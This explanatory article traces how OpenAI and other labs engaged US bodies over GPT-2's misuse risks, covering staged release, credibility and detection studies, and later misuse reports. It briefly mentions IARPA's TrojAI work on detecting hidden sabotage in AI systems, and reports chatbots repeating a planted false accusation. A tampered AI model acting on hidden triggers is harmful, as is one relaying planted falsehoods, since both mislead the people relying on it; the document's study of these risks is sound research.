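# Collaboration between AI labs and governments on the risks of language models in the late 2010s

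## The labs, the models and the public bodies involved

In the late 2010s, a few organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI), usually called labs, began talking to governments about the harm their own systems might do. These labs could be companies, non-profits or a mixture of the two, and they dealt chiefly with the United States government. Some of the contact was public, such as testimony to legislators, and some took place in talks and private briefings. The best documented case concerns OpenAI, a lab in San Francisco, and its text generator GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but delayed its full release until that November because it feared misuse.

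### Language models in 2018 and 2019

A language model is a program that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper on OpenAI's first GPT model, put the training goal in one line. For a text of tokens u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, training adjusts the model's parameters Θ (the numbers inside it, whose count is a rough measure of its size) to make this sum as large as possible:

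L(Θ) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token, given only the k tokens before it. The sum grows as the model's predictions improve. Developers can use almost any large body of writing without labeling it by hand, because the next word is the right answer. The model can also write by picking a token according to the probabilities it has computed, adding it to the text and repeating.

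GPT needed far fewer hand-labelled examples for each task than most systems of the time. OpenAI first trained it only to predict words in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then "fine-tuned" it, or trained it briefly on labelled examples of a single task. This one general design beat the best specialised systems on 9 of the 12 tasks that Radford and colleagues tried, including a test of choosing the right ending for a story, where the margin was 8.9 percentage points. Learning to predict words had evidently improved the model's performance on other tasks.

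Google's BERT followed within months. It departs a little from the definition above because Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it to fill in gaps made by hiding 15% of the tokens in a text at random. This let it use the words on both sides of a gap. The larger of two versions, with 340 million parameters, scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests on which GPT had scored 72.8. On a question-answering test built from Wikipedia passages, BERT scored 93.2, above the human score of 91.2. Google gave the model away. In *Open Sourcing BERT*, Devlin and Chang (2018) wrote that anyone in the world could now train a first-rate question-answering system in about half an hour on a single chip rented from Google. They did not discuss misuse. BERT's design suits it to analysing text, while models that read only from left to right, as GPT does, are better suited to producing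 it.

GPT-2 used the same method as GPT, with a larger model and more training data. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT, and trained on 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and approved. The three smaller versions had 124, 355 and 774 million parameters, though OpenAI's first posts gave slightly lower counts. The model showed some ability to translate, summarise and answer questions without training for any of these tasks, when a user worded the request suitably. It also wrote coherent prose, sometimes for a page or more, in the style of the opening lines it was given.

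OpenAI openly reported the model's limits. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts produced a reasonable passage, but on technical subjects it often did badly. It sometimes described fires burning under water. It scored 70.7% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a record for a machine, but people score above 92%. It was well behind specialised systems at translation and the other practical tasks. It was surprising how much scale and a simple training goal had achieved, and OpenAI expected further gains from more data and computing power.

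### The labs

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Backers including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI (2015) announced that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". But in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI said it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce what it published. It also promised to cooperate with policy institutions. The Charter gives the lab's long-term goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

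OpenAI was also raising capital in the months when it was warning the public about GPT-2. In March 2019, a month after announcing the model, it moved most of its staff into a new "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in (OpenAI, 2019). The company had about 100 employees in three groups: capabilities, safety and policy. In July, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, contrasted this with the founders' opposition to corporate control of the technology.

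Jack Clark, OpenAI's communications director and later its policy director, handled much of the company's contact with officials. In a podcast interview given on the day of the GPT-2 announcement, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, he described himself as a translator and estimated that he spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers and others. He argued that companies usually send a lobbyist who knows politics to speak for their engineers, which leaves both sides poorly informed.

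The other labs were larger or richer. In 2017, Google researchers had developed the Transformer, the network design behind both GPT and BERT. Google's parent company also owned DeepMind, a London lab Google had bought in 2014. DeepMind appears once in the chronology OpenAI published in August 2019, for a discussion of GPT-2 and publication norms, which are researchers' shared expectations about what to publish and when.

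Microsoft had an early experience of misuse in 2016, when Twitter users fed its chatbot Tay abuse until it repeated some. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's long report on GPT-2, treats the episode as the standard example of harm by unskilled users. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon worked together on a contest to detect deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or sound made with AI. A committee of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum for AI companies and civil-society groups, advised them on the contest's design. The report's account of this industry collaboration mentions no government body.

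Other organizations could also build such models. By August 2019 the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model of GPT-2's type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the version OpenAI was still withholding.

### The public bodies

Committees of the US Congress question witnesses and draft laws but do not test technology. Jack Clark of OpenAI testified before a House subcommittee on information technology in April 2018 (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*), and OpenAI testified in Congress again in June 2019, on synthetic media (text, images, sound or video that AI has made or altered). For technical help, Congress could turn to its research service and to its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which had published a study of AI the month before Clark testified. Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment had closed in 1995.

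The State Department set up the Global Engagement Center in April 2016 to counter terrorist messaging, and that December Congress widened its task to include propaganda and disinformation by foreign states. The department's 2018 web page *Global Engagement Center* described a staff that included people on loan from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and reported wide consultation with outsiders, including private-sector experts. Language models, which could produce fluent text cheaply, were clearly relevant to the Center's work. However, the Center had only modest influence within government. The Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department's Global Engagement Center* (2024) cites the department's inspector general, who found that the Center supported other agencies' efforts when the law required it to lead them. The Center closed in December 2024.

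DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was one of two agencies that paid for research. It had run a programme on detecting manipulated media since 2016, according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025). In August 2019 it briefed possible contractors on a successor, Semantic Forensics. A slide from DARPA (2019) on the "incredible pace" of synthetic media lists "unsupervised text generation" among the advances of the preceding year, a phrase that fits GPT-2 well. In September, DARPA's *Uncovering the Who, Why, and How Behind Manipulated Media* (2019) counted text among the threatening media and warned that convincing fakes no longer required a large group of experts.

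IARPA, which does similar work for the intelligence agencies, ran TrojAI, a programme to find ways of detecting hidden sabotage in a finished AI system before anyone put it to use. Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019) dates the first announcement to December 2018. TrojAI did involve examining AI models for danger, but only the danger that an enemy had tampered with systems the agencies themselves might use, so an untampered GPT-2 lay outside its scope.

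The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements and technical standards for American industry. A presidential order of February 2019 directed it to plan the government's role in AI standards. It submitted *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) that August, after a workshop and comments from more than 40 organisations. NIST cannot compel companies to act. Its announcement, *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*, calls it a "nonregulatory agency" and says that work on standards specific to AI "has only recently begun in earnest".

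A select committee of the House of Lords took evidence on AI and reported in April 2018, and the British government set up an advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in the same year. The European Commission appointed a group of outside experts in 2018, which issued ethics guidelines in April 2019. These three bodies could make recommendations but could not give orders to a lab. For GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues name only American government contacts, Congress and the Global Engagement Center.

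No country yet had a law written for language models. General laws on fraud and defamation covered some possible misuses, and the American bill that Clark mentioned in his podcast interview concerned synthetic images. No government had an institute that tested such models either; the first were set up in 2023. Clark testified in 2018 that DARPA, IARPA, NIST and two bodies serving Congress were each assessing some part of AI, and he suggested that one agency take the lead. A developer with a worrying model therefore had no duty to report it and no office responsible for receiving such a report. In November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues still called it an open question how a lab should notify those who might be affected by misuse.

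### Five meanings of collaboration

Since no law required any of this contact, its form depended on what each side chose to offer. "Collaboration" can stand for at least five different arrangements:

- Informing: the lab tells officials what a system can do or what it fears. The lab chooses the facts, and officials have no independent means of checking them.
- Advising: the lab recommends a course of action, such as a new programme or a law. Officials may ignore it, and the lab may have an interest in the answer.
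- Joint research: both sides put staff, data or methods into a common question and share the findings.
- Access: the lab lets officials use or examine the model itself. They can then test what the lab has told them, within whatever terms it sets.
- Funding: the lab takes public money through a grant, a contract or an investment, and acquires a reason to keep the funder content.

These forms of collaboration are listed roughly from the least commitment to the most, but a lab can take up a later one without going through the earlier ones. They can also occur separately or together. A company can hold a government contract and tell its funder little about its other work, while a witness at a hearing usually both informs and advises. Access is most useful to a government that wants to judge a danger for itself, because only access lets officials use the model themselves.

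Solaiman and colleagues mention Clark's talk at the Global Engagement Center in a footnote listing OpenAI's speeches and interviews about GPT-2, but give neither its date nor its content. The footnote is evidence that OpenAI informed the center about GPT-2. Clark may also have offered advice, but the footnote does not establish this, and it gives no sign of shared research, access or money. One talk is not enough to show that OpenAI "worked with the State Department" on GPT-2. OpenAI did let outsiders study the unreleased model that year under written agreements, but the four partners it named were all academic institutions.

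### Chronology, 2016 to 2019

- March 2016: Microsoft withdraws its chatbot Tay and apologises.
- April 2016: The State Department sets up the Global Engagement Center.
- 2016: DARPA starts its Media Forensics programme.
- December 2016: Congress extends the Center's task to propaganda by foreign states.
- 2017: Google researchers publish the Transformer; the first deepfakes circulate.
- February 2018: OpenAI and other institutions publish a report on malicious uses of AI.
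- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter, and Clark testifies to a House subcommittee.
- June 2018: OpenAI presents GPT.
- October–November 2018: Google describes BERT and releases it to everyone.
- December 2018: IARPA announces TrojAI.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases only the smallest version.
- March 2019: OpenAI creates its capped-profit company.
- May 2019: OpenAI releases the 355-million-parameter version.
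- June 2019: OpenAI testifies in Congress on synthetic media.
- July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI.
- August 2019: NIST submits its standards plan; OpenAI releases the 774-million-parameter version.
- September 2019: DARPA publicises Semantic Forensics.
- November 2019: OpenAI releases the full GPT-2.

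## What the danger was thought to be, and the evidence for it

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or fake posts on social media, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). People already wrote such material by hand, but OpenAI argued that GPT-2, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, was "reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns" (efforts to spread false material on purpose).

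Clark told the House intelligence committee in June 2019 that the concern arose from tests before the announcement. Staff found that when they gave the model an opening in the style of a news report, it tended to continue with text that read like news, and they began to think about "troll-grade propaganda" and imitations of people who had published a lot online. They also had one working demonstration, a version of GPT-2 further trained on Amazon reviews that could write reviews with a chosen star rating and product category. But Clark admitted that OpenAI did not know how to gather evidence about the threat systematically, or how to weigh the threat against the model's usefulness to science.

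The argument about cost is that language models make convincing text cheaper, and that the cost of text was what held propagandists and fraudsters back. Most of the research in 2019 dealt with how cheap and how good the text was. Evidence about how much the text mattered to a campaign came much later.

People sometimes confuse this danger with bias or with the prospect of AGI. Bias is a model's tendency to produce prejudiced text even when its user means no harm. OpenAI mentioned biased language in February as one reason for holding GPT-2 back, but by November it treated bias as a separate problem. It published a "model card", a short statement of the model's known faults, and described probes of gender, racial and religious bias that it called "not comprehensive". As for AGI, Clark told the committee that OpenAI had built GPT-2 as part of its research towards AGI, and that learning to handle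 fake media would help society to handle later systems. But the danger he described came from people using GPT-2, and did not depend on the model having aims of its own.

### Who might misuse GPT-2

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill and few resources, who act out of ideology or curiosity, like the Twitter users who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay. They could feed GPT-2 malicious prompts, but they could not easily tamper with its training data because OpenAI had already finished training it.

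The middle group could program well enough to build a product, such as a spam bot. Developers had already written tools that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to the chat service Discord. Solaiman and colleagues thought that turning such tools into a working malicious system would be slow, and saw little immediate risk.

The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state. These groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2.

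OpenAI looked for misuse on websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. The people it found discussing how to misuse GPT-2 showed little understanding of the technology. Their discussion seemed to follow the press coverage and had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found a few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. In November it reported some discussion of spam and phishing, but still no sign that anyone had started building anything.

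This method treats public discussion as an early sign of private work, which is reasonable for amateurs because they need advice and borrowed code. A state agency has its own engineers and no reason to discuss its plans on a forum. It could download the released versions of GPT-2 and run them on its own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor them, and the better output would pass for ordinary people's posts. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such groups were hard to observe even with expert help. They thought governments and specialist security companies were better placed to track them, and wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to the task. They knew that several governments had experimented with language models, but gave no details. When OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, it was relying partly on what it called "expert-informed inferences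 about unobservable uses".

### Whether readers believed the text

In the summer of 2019, Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, and Miles McCain, founder of the group Politiwatch, tested whether people would believe fake news articles written by GPT-2. They gave the model's 355-million-parameter version the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, had it write 20 continuations, and picked the three most convincing. About 500 people then read the real opening, followed by either one of these three texts or the rest of the real article.

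Kreps and McCain described the results in a *Foreign Affairs* article, which Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. 72% of readers found the best synthetic text credible and 58% the worst, compared with 83% for the real *Times* article. About a quarter of readers said they would share what they had read on social media, whether it was real or synthetic. Solaiman and colleagues put the overall credibility of the hand-picked texts at about 66%. When Kreps and McCain repeated the experiment with the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter versions, credibility rose to about 75%, which was not significantly different from the real article's. One text from the 774-million version scored higher than the *Times* article.

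The study's design favored GPT-2, because every reader began with genuine journalism and people had thrown away the worst output. MIT Technology Review, which tried the tool in February 2019, found that it often produced "superficially coherent gibberish". Kreps and McCain replied that a real campaign would work the same way, with a person writing the false opening and the model supplying the body of the article. But this limits the saving, since someone still has to invent the lie and read six or seven drafts for each one used.

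The selection was also less strict than it sounds. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the academic paper that Kreps and McCain wrote with Miles Brundage of OpenAI, has an appendix listing the kinds of error they filtered out. Its examples include a congressman who chairs a committee that does not exist, and a statement that "DPRK", the abbreviation for North Korea's official name, is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Yet both errors appear in the texts that the appendix reprints as the ones shown to readers, most of whom found them credible.

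In a follow-up that autumn, Kreps and McCain no longer had a person select the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, from only the first sentence of the same article. A script removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, on scales from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and converted the total to a 1–10 scale.

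The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. A score of 6.91 corresponds to ratings of just under 3 out of 4. The smallest version scored clearly lower, but the difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. The full model's advantage came mainly from its highest-rated texts. Of its 200 readers, 19 gave top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million version.

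The automated test was closer to mass spam, where nobody reads each message before sending it. It also helped explain why model size made so little difference. Larger models were more accurate, but readers cared more about whether a story was plausible, and they often explained away its errors. Some readers could not follow the argument, and one complained about a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two nuclear wars. Several suspected "fake news", but none said they doubted that a person had written it. Kreps and McCain reported no score for the real article on the new scale, so the follow-up does not show that unselected GPT-2 text could match the *Times*.

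Readers can also believe a story without changing their minds because of it. In a later experiment, Kreps and colleagues gave readers articles on immigration from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press, or GPT-2's imitations of them. None of the stories, real or synthetic, changed readers' attitudes to immigration. Kreps and McCain had already argued in *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, published by Brookings, that propagandists might have other aims, such as hardening existing divisions or producing so much noise that citizens stop listening. A survey in which each person reads one article cannot test for either effect.

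### Whether software or people could detect it

If software could reliably recognise machine-written text, platforms could remove it however convincing it was. How hard this is depends partly on how the writer uses the model. At each step a user can let GPT-2 draw from its whole vocabulary, or restrict it to the 40 most probable next words. The restriction makes the text more predictable and therefore easier for software to recognise. A user can also fine-tune the model on a particular kind of writing. Solaiman and colleagues reported these results from their own work and that of others:

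| Method | Accuracy | What it assumes about the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier using the frequency of words and word pairs | 88% for the smallest GPT-2, falling to 74% for the largest | Uses the model as released and its whole vocabulary |
| The same classifier, with GPT-2 restricted to 40 words | 97% falling to 93% | Accepts more predictable text |
| GPT-2's own probabilities, with the same restriction | 83–85% | Does not fine-tune the model; accuracy was 76% after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews |
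| Detector built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT | About 95% for the largest GPT-2 | Writes fairly long passages, with settings like those in the detector's training data |
| People without and with GLTR, a tool that highlights improbable words | 54% rising to 72% | Leaves the statistical traces that GLTR displays |

Half of the samples in OpenAI's own tests were real, so guessing would have scored 50%. The simple classifier's decline suggested that detection would get harder as models grew. The RoBERTa detector was more accurate, but it did no better than guessing when OpenAI trained it only on text from the 40-word setting and tested it on text from the whole vocabulary. Training on more varied samples largely solved this problem, as long as the adversary did not find a new way to write. The detector also needed about 70 words to pass 90% accuracy, and many social media posts are shorter.

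Ippolito and colleagues found that text generated from a restricted vocabulary was harder for people to recognize as machine-written but easier for software. Paid online workers in that study did about as well as chance, while university students who had first gone through examples together did much better.

Even 95% is too low for a detector working alone, because most posts on a platform come from people. Suppose that 1 post in 100 is machine-written and that the detector judges 95% of both kinds correctly. The chance that a flagged post really is machine-written is then:

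P(machine | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

People would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. With 99.9% accuracy, 91% of flagged posts would be machine-written. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would probably need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.99%.

The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied what a more determined adversary could do by fine-tuning GPT-2 on extremist writing. Its researchers found that the fine-tuned model could produce text consistent with the ideology of its sources. Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect with GROVER, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. But GROVER almost never labeled human writing as machine-generated, so the researchers reasoned that if it flagged even 1 or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts,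 investigators would have good grounds to suspect a language model. Their sample was small, but judging a whole network is more promising than judging each post separately.

Platforms can also look at metadata, such as how fast an account writes, which accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. These signals do not depend on the quality of the text. Solaiman and colleagues noted that large platforms already relied on them against human propagandists, and expected metadata to matter more as synthetic text improved.

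### From "minimal evidence of misuse" to low risk

Solaiman and colleagues listed "minimal evidence of misuse so far" among the reasons for their confidence in releasing the two largest versions. How much weight this deserves depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse if it happened. Bayes' rule gives the relation, where "odds" means the probability that misuse is happening divided by the probability that it is not:

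odds after seeing nothing = odds before × P(seeing nothing | misuse) / P(seeing nothing | no misuse)

Suppose that watching forums would reveal 80% of misuse by amateurs but only 5% of misuse by states, and would raise no false alarms. Seeing nothing would then cut the odds of misuse by amateurs by 80%, and the odds of misuse by states by just 5%. These percentages are invented, but misuse by states was harder to detect this way, so OpenAI had learned very little about it, though it had learned something about misuse by amateurs.

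The lack of misuse was also weak evidence of what people would do with the full model, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of the nine months. It was not safe to extend the finding to later models either, since OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as synthetic text became more reliable.

In OpenAI's report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that threats from less skilled groups were less immediate than they had thought, but that sophisticated criminals or states might be operating undetected. OpenAI also had two arguments for release that concerned how much harm it would add, and so did not depend on misuse being rare: others could build similar models, and the full GPT-2 seemed only slightly more convincing than the version already public.

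The argument that a new release adds only a little can mislead if a lab repeats it at every step, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. The previous step had been larger. The Cornell follow-up found a clear difference between the 355-million and 774-million versions, but only after OpenAI had released both. In its August post releasing the 774-million version, OpenAI wrote that the first Cornell results and research on GROVER made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

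The evidence for alarm was also incomplete. The 2019 studies showed that GPT-2 could produce credible text and that detection was imperfect, but not that anyone was using the model to do serious harm or that cheaper text would make a propaganda campaign more effective.

### What the misuse record of 2025 and 2026 shows

The models soon improved. GPT-3, which OpenAI unveiled in 2020, wrote news stories that most readers took for human work, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Misuse also became easier for OpenAI to detect, because people use ChatGPT through the company's own service. OpenAI can therefore investigate suspicious accounts, which it could not do when people ran GPT-2 on their own machines. Its threat reports now contain examples of all the main misuses it feared in 2019.

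Spam and fraud are common among the reported cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases, including comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines and deceptive job schemes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, in which a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist before people took over the conversation. OpenAI thought it was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, an estimate based largely on the scammers' own messages. Another group posed as lawyers and the FBI's internet crime unit and offered to recover money that its targets had lost to other scams.

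The same report describes misuse by the kind of state-backed group that OpenAI could not observe in 2019. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", and OpenAI learned of the operations through these requests. The operations appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and included harassing dissidents, posting in bulk and impersonating American officials.

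Influence campaigns have varied widely in their success. OpenAI grades them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) puts two campaigns of probable Chinese origin in Category One. They attacked American data centres and tariffs, and most of their posts drew little or no response. OpenAI had its own interest in the subject, since it needs data centres and one campaign was linked to accounts attacking the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) puts a fake think tank at the lower end of Category Three. ChatGPT wrote posts promoting the think tank, but its website relied on the older method of copying other people's work, which accounted for 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked.

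Two cases OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 were more serious. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), an Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false bylines, and a Russian operation in Latin America was the first OpenAI had rated Category Five. Yet the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what their front organisation published seemed to be original research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for.

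These cases help with the part of the cost argument that the 2019 studies left open. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the use of AI, so an audience was still hard to get even though text had become cheap to produce. Cheap text can also help propagandists reach an audience, however. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee turned whistleblower, pointed out in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that they can keep rewording a post until some versions get past a platform's moderators.

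Much of what governments know reaches the public only through the press. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Drozdiak (2026) cited people familiar with American intelligence who said all three countries were using AI for disinformation before the November elections, and that Russia was the most aggressive. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told her the tools could also help foreign operators plan campaigns and choose their targets, whereas OpenAI's original list had dealt mainly with writing the disinformation.

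AI systems have also begun to spread falsehoods that people planted elsewhere. In October 2026 a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked the video to a Russian group. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by the former intelligence official Jessica Brandt, reports that more than 850,000 people saw the video on its first day. By the next morning, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it.

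OpenAI's reports cover only operators it caught using its services, so they cannot show how common misuse is. The Chinese operation also used models that ran on its own computers, where no American company could monitor them. When its operator asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the model refused, but later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

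## Withholding a model and sharing it with chosen researchers

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the larger versions, the training code and the training data because of the dangers it saw in the model. The company published a technical paper, samples of GPT-2's writing and OpenAI's reasons for caution. This gave outsiders enough information to dispute the decision, but it also helped anyone who wanted to copy the model by showing that it was possible and roughly how to build it. Keeping GPT-2's existence secret would have helped imitators less, but the public would have had no warning of the dangers.

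By May OpenAI had settled on two methods, staged release and model-sharing partnerships. Staged release means publishing a model's smaller versions first and its larger ones later, with time between to study the effects. A model-sharing partnership is an agreement that gives a chosen outside group access to an unreleased model for research. OpenAI combined the two, so its partners could study the large versions while the public had only the smaller ones.

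### The four releases

The version of GPT-2 OpenAI published on 14 February had 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion. OpenAI withheld the larger versions to keep people from using them to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. It called this an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion. It promised to discuss the strategy in public again within six months, but did not promise to release anything more.

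OpenAI employees later described further motives to Toby Shevlane, who reported them in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled people saying that OpenAI should not release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used the model to generate false stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and colleagues who saw samples grew more worried. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related model and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron did not expect Google to take unusual precautions and wanted OpenAI to frame the debate first. Cameron and a colleague also called the decision to withhold the model partly symbolic. They hoped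 to change publication habits before models became dangerous enough for those habits to matter.

In May OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version and first described its policy as staged release. It judged the risk of misuse to be higher than with the smallest version but substantially lower than with the full model, and it believed that many others could already train a model as capable. It also published about 250,000 samples of output for each combination of model size and sampling setting, including from the versions it was still withholding, so that researchers could study detection and bias without having the models.

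OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, after the six months it had set itself. Research on credibility and detection had made OpenAI more cautious, but the company had found no attempts at malicious use. It had also seen people use the public versions to complete computer code, correct grammar and build question-answering systems for medicine, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months. It wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the new version could change the plan, but did not say how serious a finding would have to be.

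OpenAI released the full model in November, citing the lack of strong evidence of misuse and the fact that its text was only slightly more credible than the August version's. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". By then the delay could do little to keep the technology from the public, and it was useful mainly as a demonstration.

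### The four research partners

OpenAI named its four partners in August. All had access to the full model as well as the 774-million-parameter version. Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute conducted the studies of credibility and extremist writing described earlier. The University of Oregon developed probes for bias in the model. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's output after fine-tuning on a particular subject, and whether a detector built for one language model worked on another.

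The partners worked under a non-commercial legal agreement, which OpenAI published so that other organisations could reuse it. OpenAI said that the partners' research would influence its later releases, but it kept the release decisions to itself. Shevlane found that outside researchers were not central to judging the risk, and that OpenAI relied more on its own monitoring for misuse. OpenAI prioritised stopping the model from spreading over giving researchers wider access when the two conflicted.

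None of the four partners was a government body. OpenAI did say that it would discuss larger models with policymakers, so officials may have had some influence, but nothing in its posts suggests that an official tested a withheld version. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI distrusted governments, because no agency had the job of testing language models, whereas the universities had people who already studied extremism, persuasion and bias and could publish what they found. A government might also have wanted to use the model itself, since state-backed groups were among those most likely to misuse it seriously. OpenAI picked its own examiners and looked for them in universities, but it did not explain why, and there is no public sign that an agency asked for access and was refused. By 2025 OpenAI was also working with governments, and *How we think about safety and alignment* listed partnerships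 with the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI models.

### GROVER, CTRL and the search for shared norms

Several other developers copied the approach. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, decided in May not to release a large GPT-2 model. That summer AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and pointed out that this matched the size of other models' public versions.

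The makers of GROVER, which could both write and detect fake news, shared their model more widely than OpenAI did. They published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams after vetting each applicant. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the project, explained why in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. Zellers argued that GROVER's articles were not yet good enough to do much damage, and that a propagandist would still need much human labour to keep them on message. The largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build a bigger one. Researchers also needed the model itself, because a strong generator could be turned into a strong detector.

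Zellers considered a compromise in which researchers could query the model without downloading it, but he thought this would either fail to stop misuse or hinder research on defences. He was also unhappy with the vetting of researchers, which took a lot of time. The team had made up the rules "in a completely unilateral way", so the next group might choose different ones. He suggested that reviewers could examine the code of a smaller model and vote on whether its makers should publish the larger one.

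The Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, tried to develop common rules for publishing AI research. It co-hosted a dinner on the subject with OpenAI in the spring of 2019 and published a summary of the discussion. In June the two began a research project to draw up questions for scientists to ask themselves before publishing, and possible frameworks for deciding whether to publish. One difficulty was that AI research advances in small steps. A member of the Partnership's staff asked Shevlane at what point a piece of research becomes risky "if it's just incremental improvements", and admitted they had no good answer yet.

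Salesforce, the business software company, released its trained language model CTRL in full in September 2019. CTRL had 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-2. Before the release, experts at the Partnership reviewed the plan, and Salesforce's researchers worked through ways people might misuse the model. The researchers attached a code of conduct, which they acknowledged had no legal force, and asked users to email them about what they were doing with CTRL. Salesforce and OpenAI agreed that a lab should think about misuse before publishing, but they reached opposite decisions about models of nearly the same size. CSET observed in its review of the year that the field did not agree on firm norms in 2019.

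### The replications

OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two attempts became public, and both used computing power that Google gave researchers for free.

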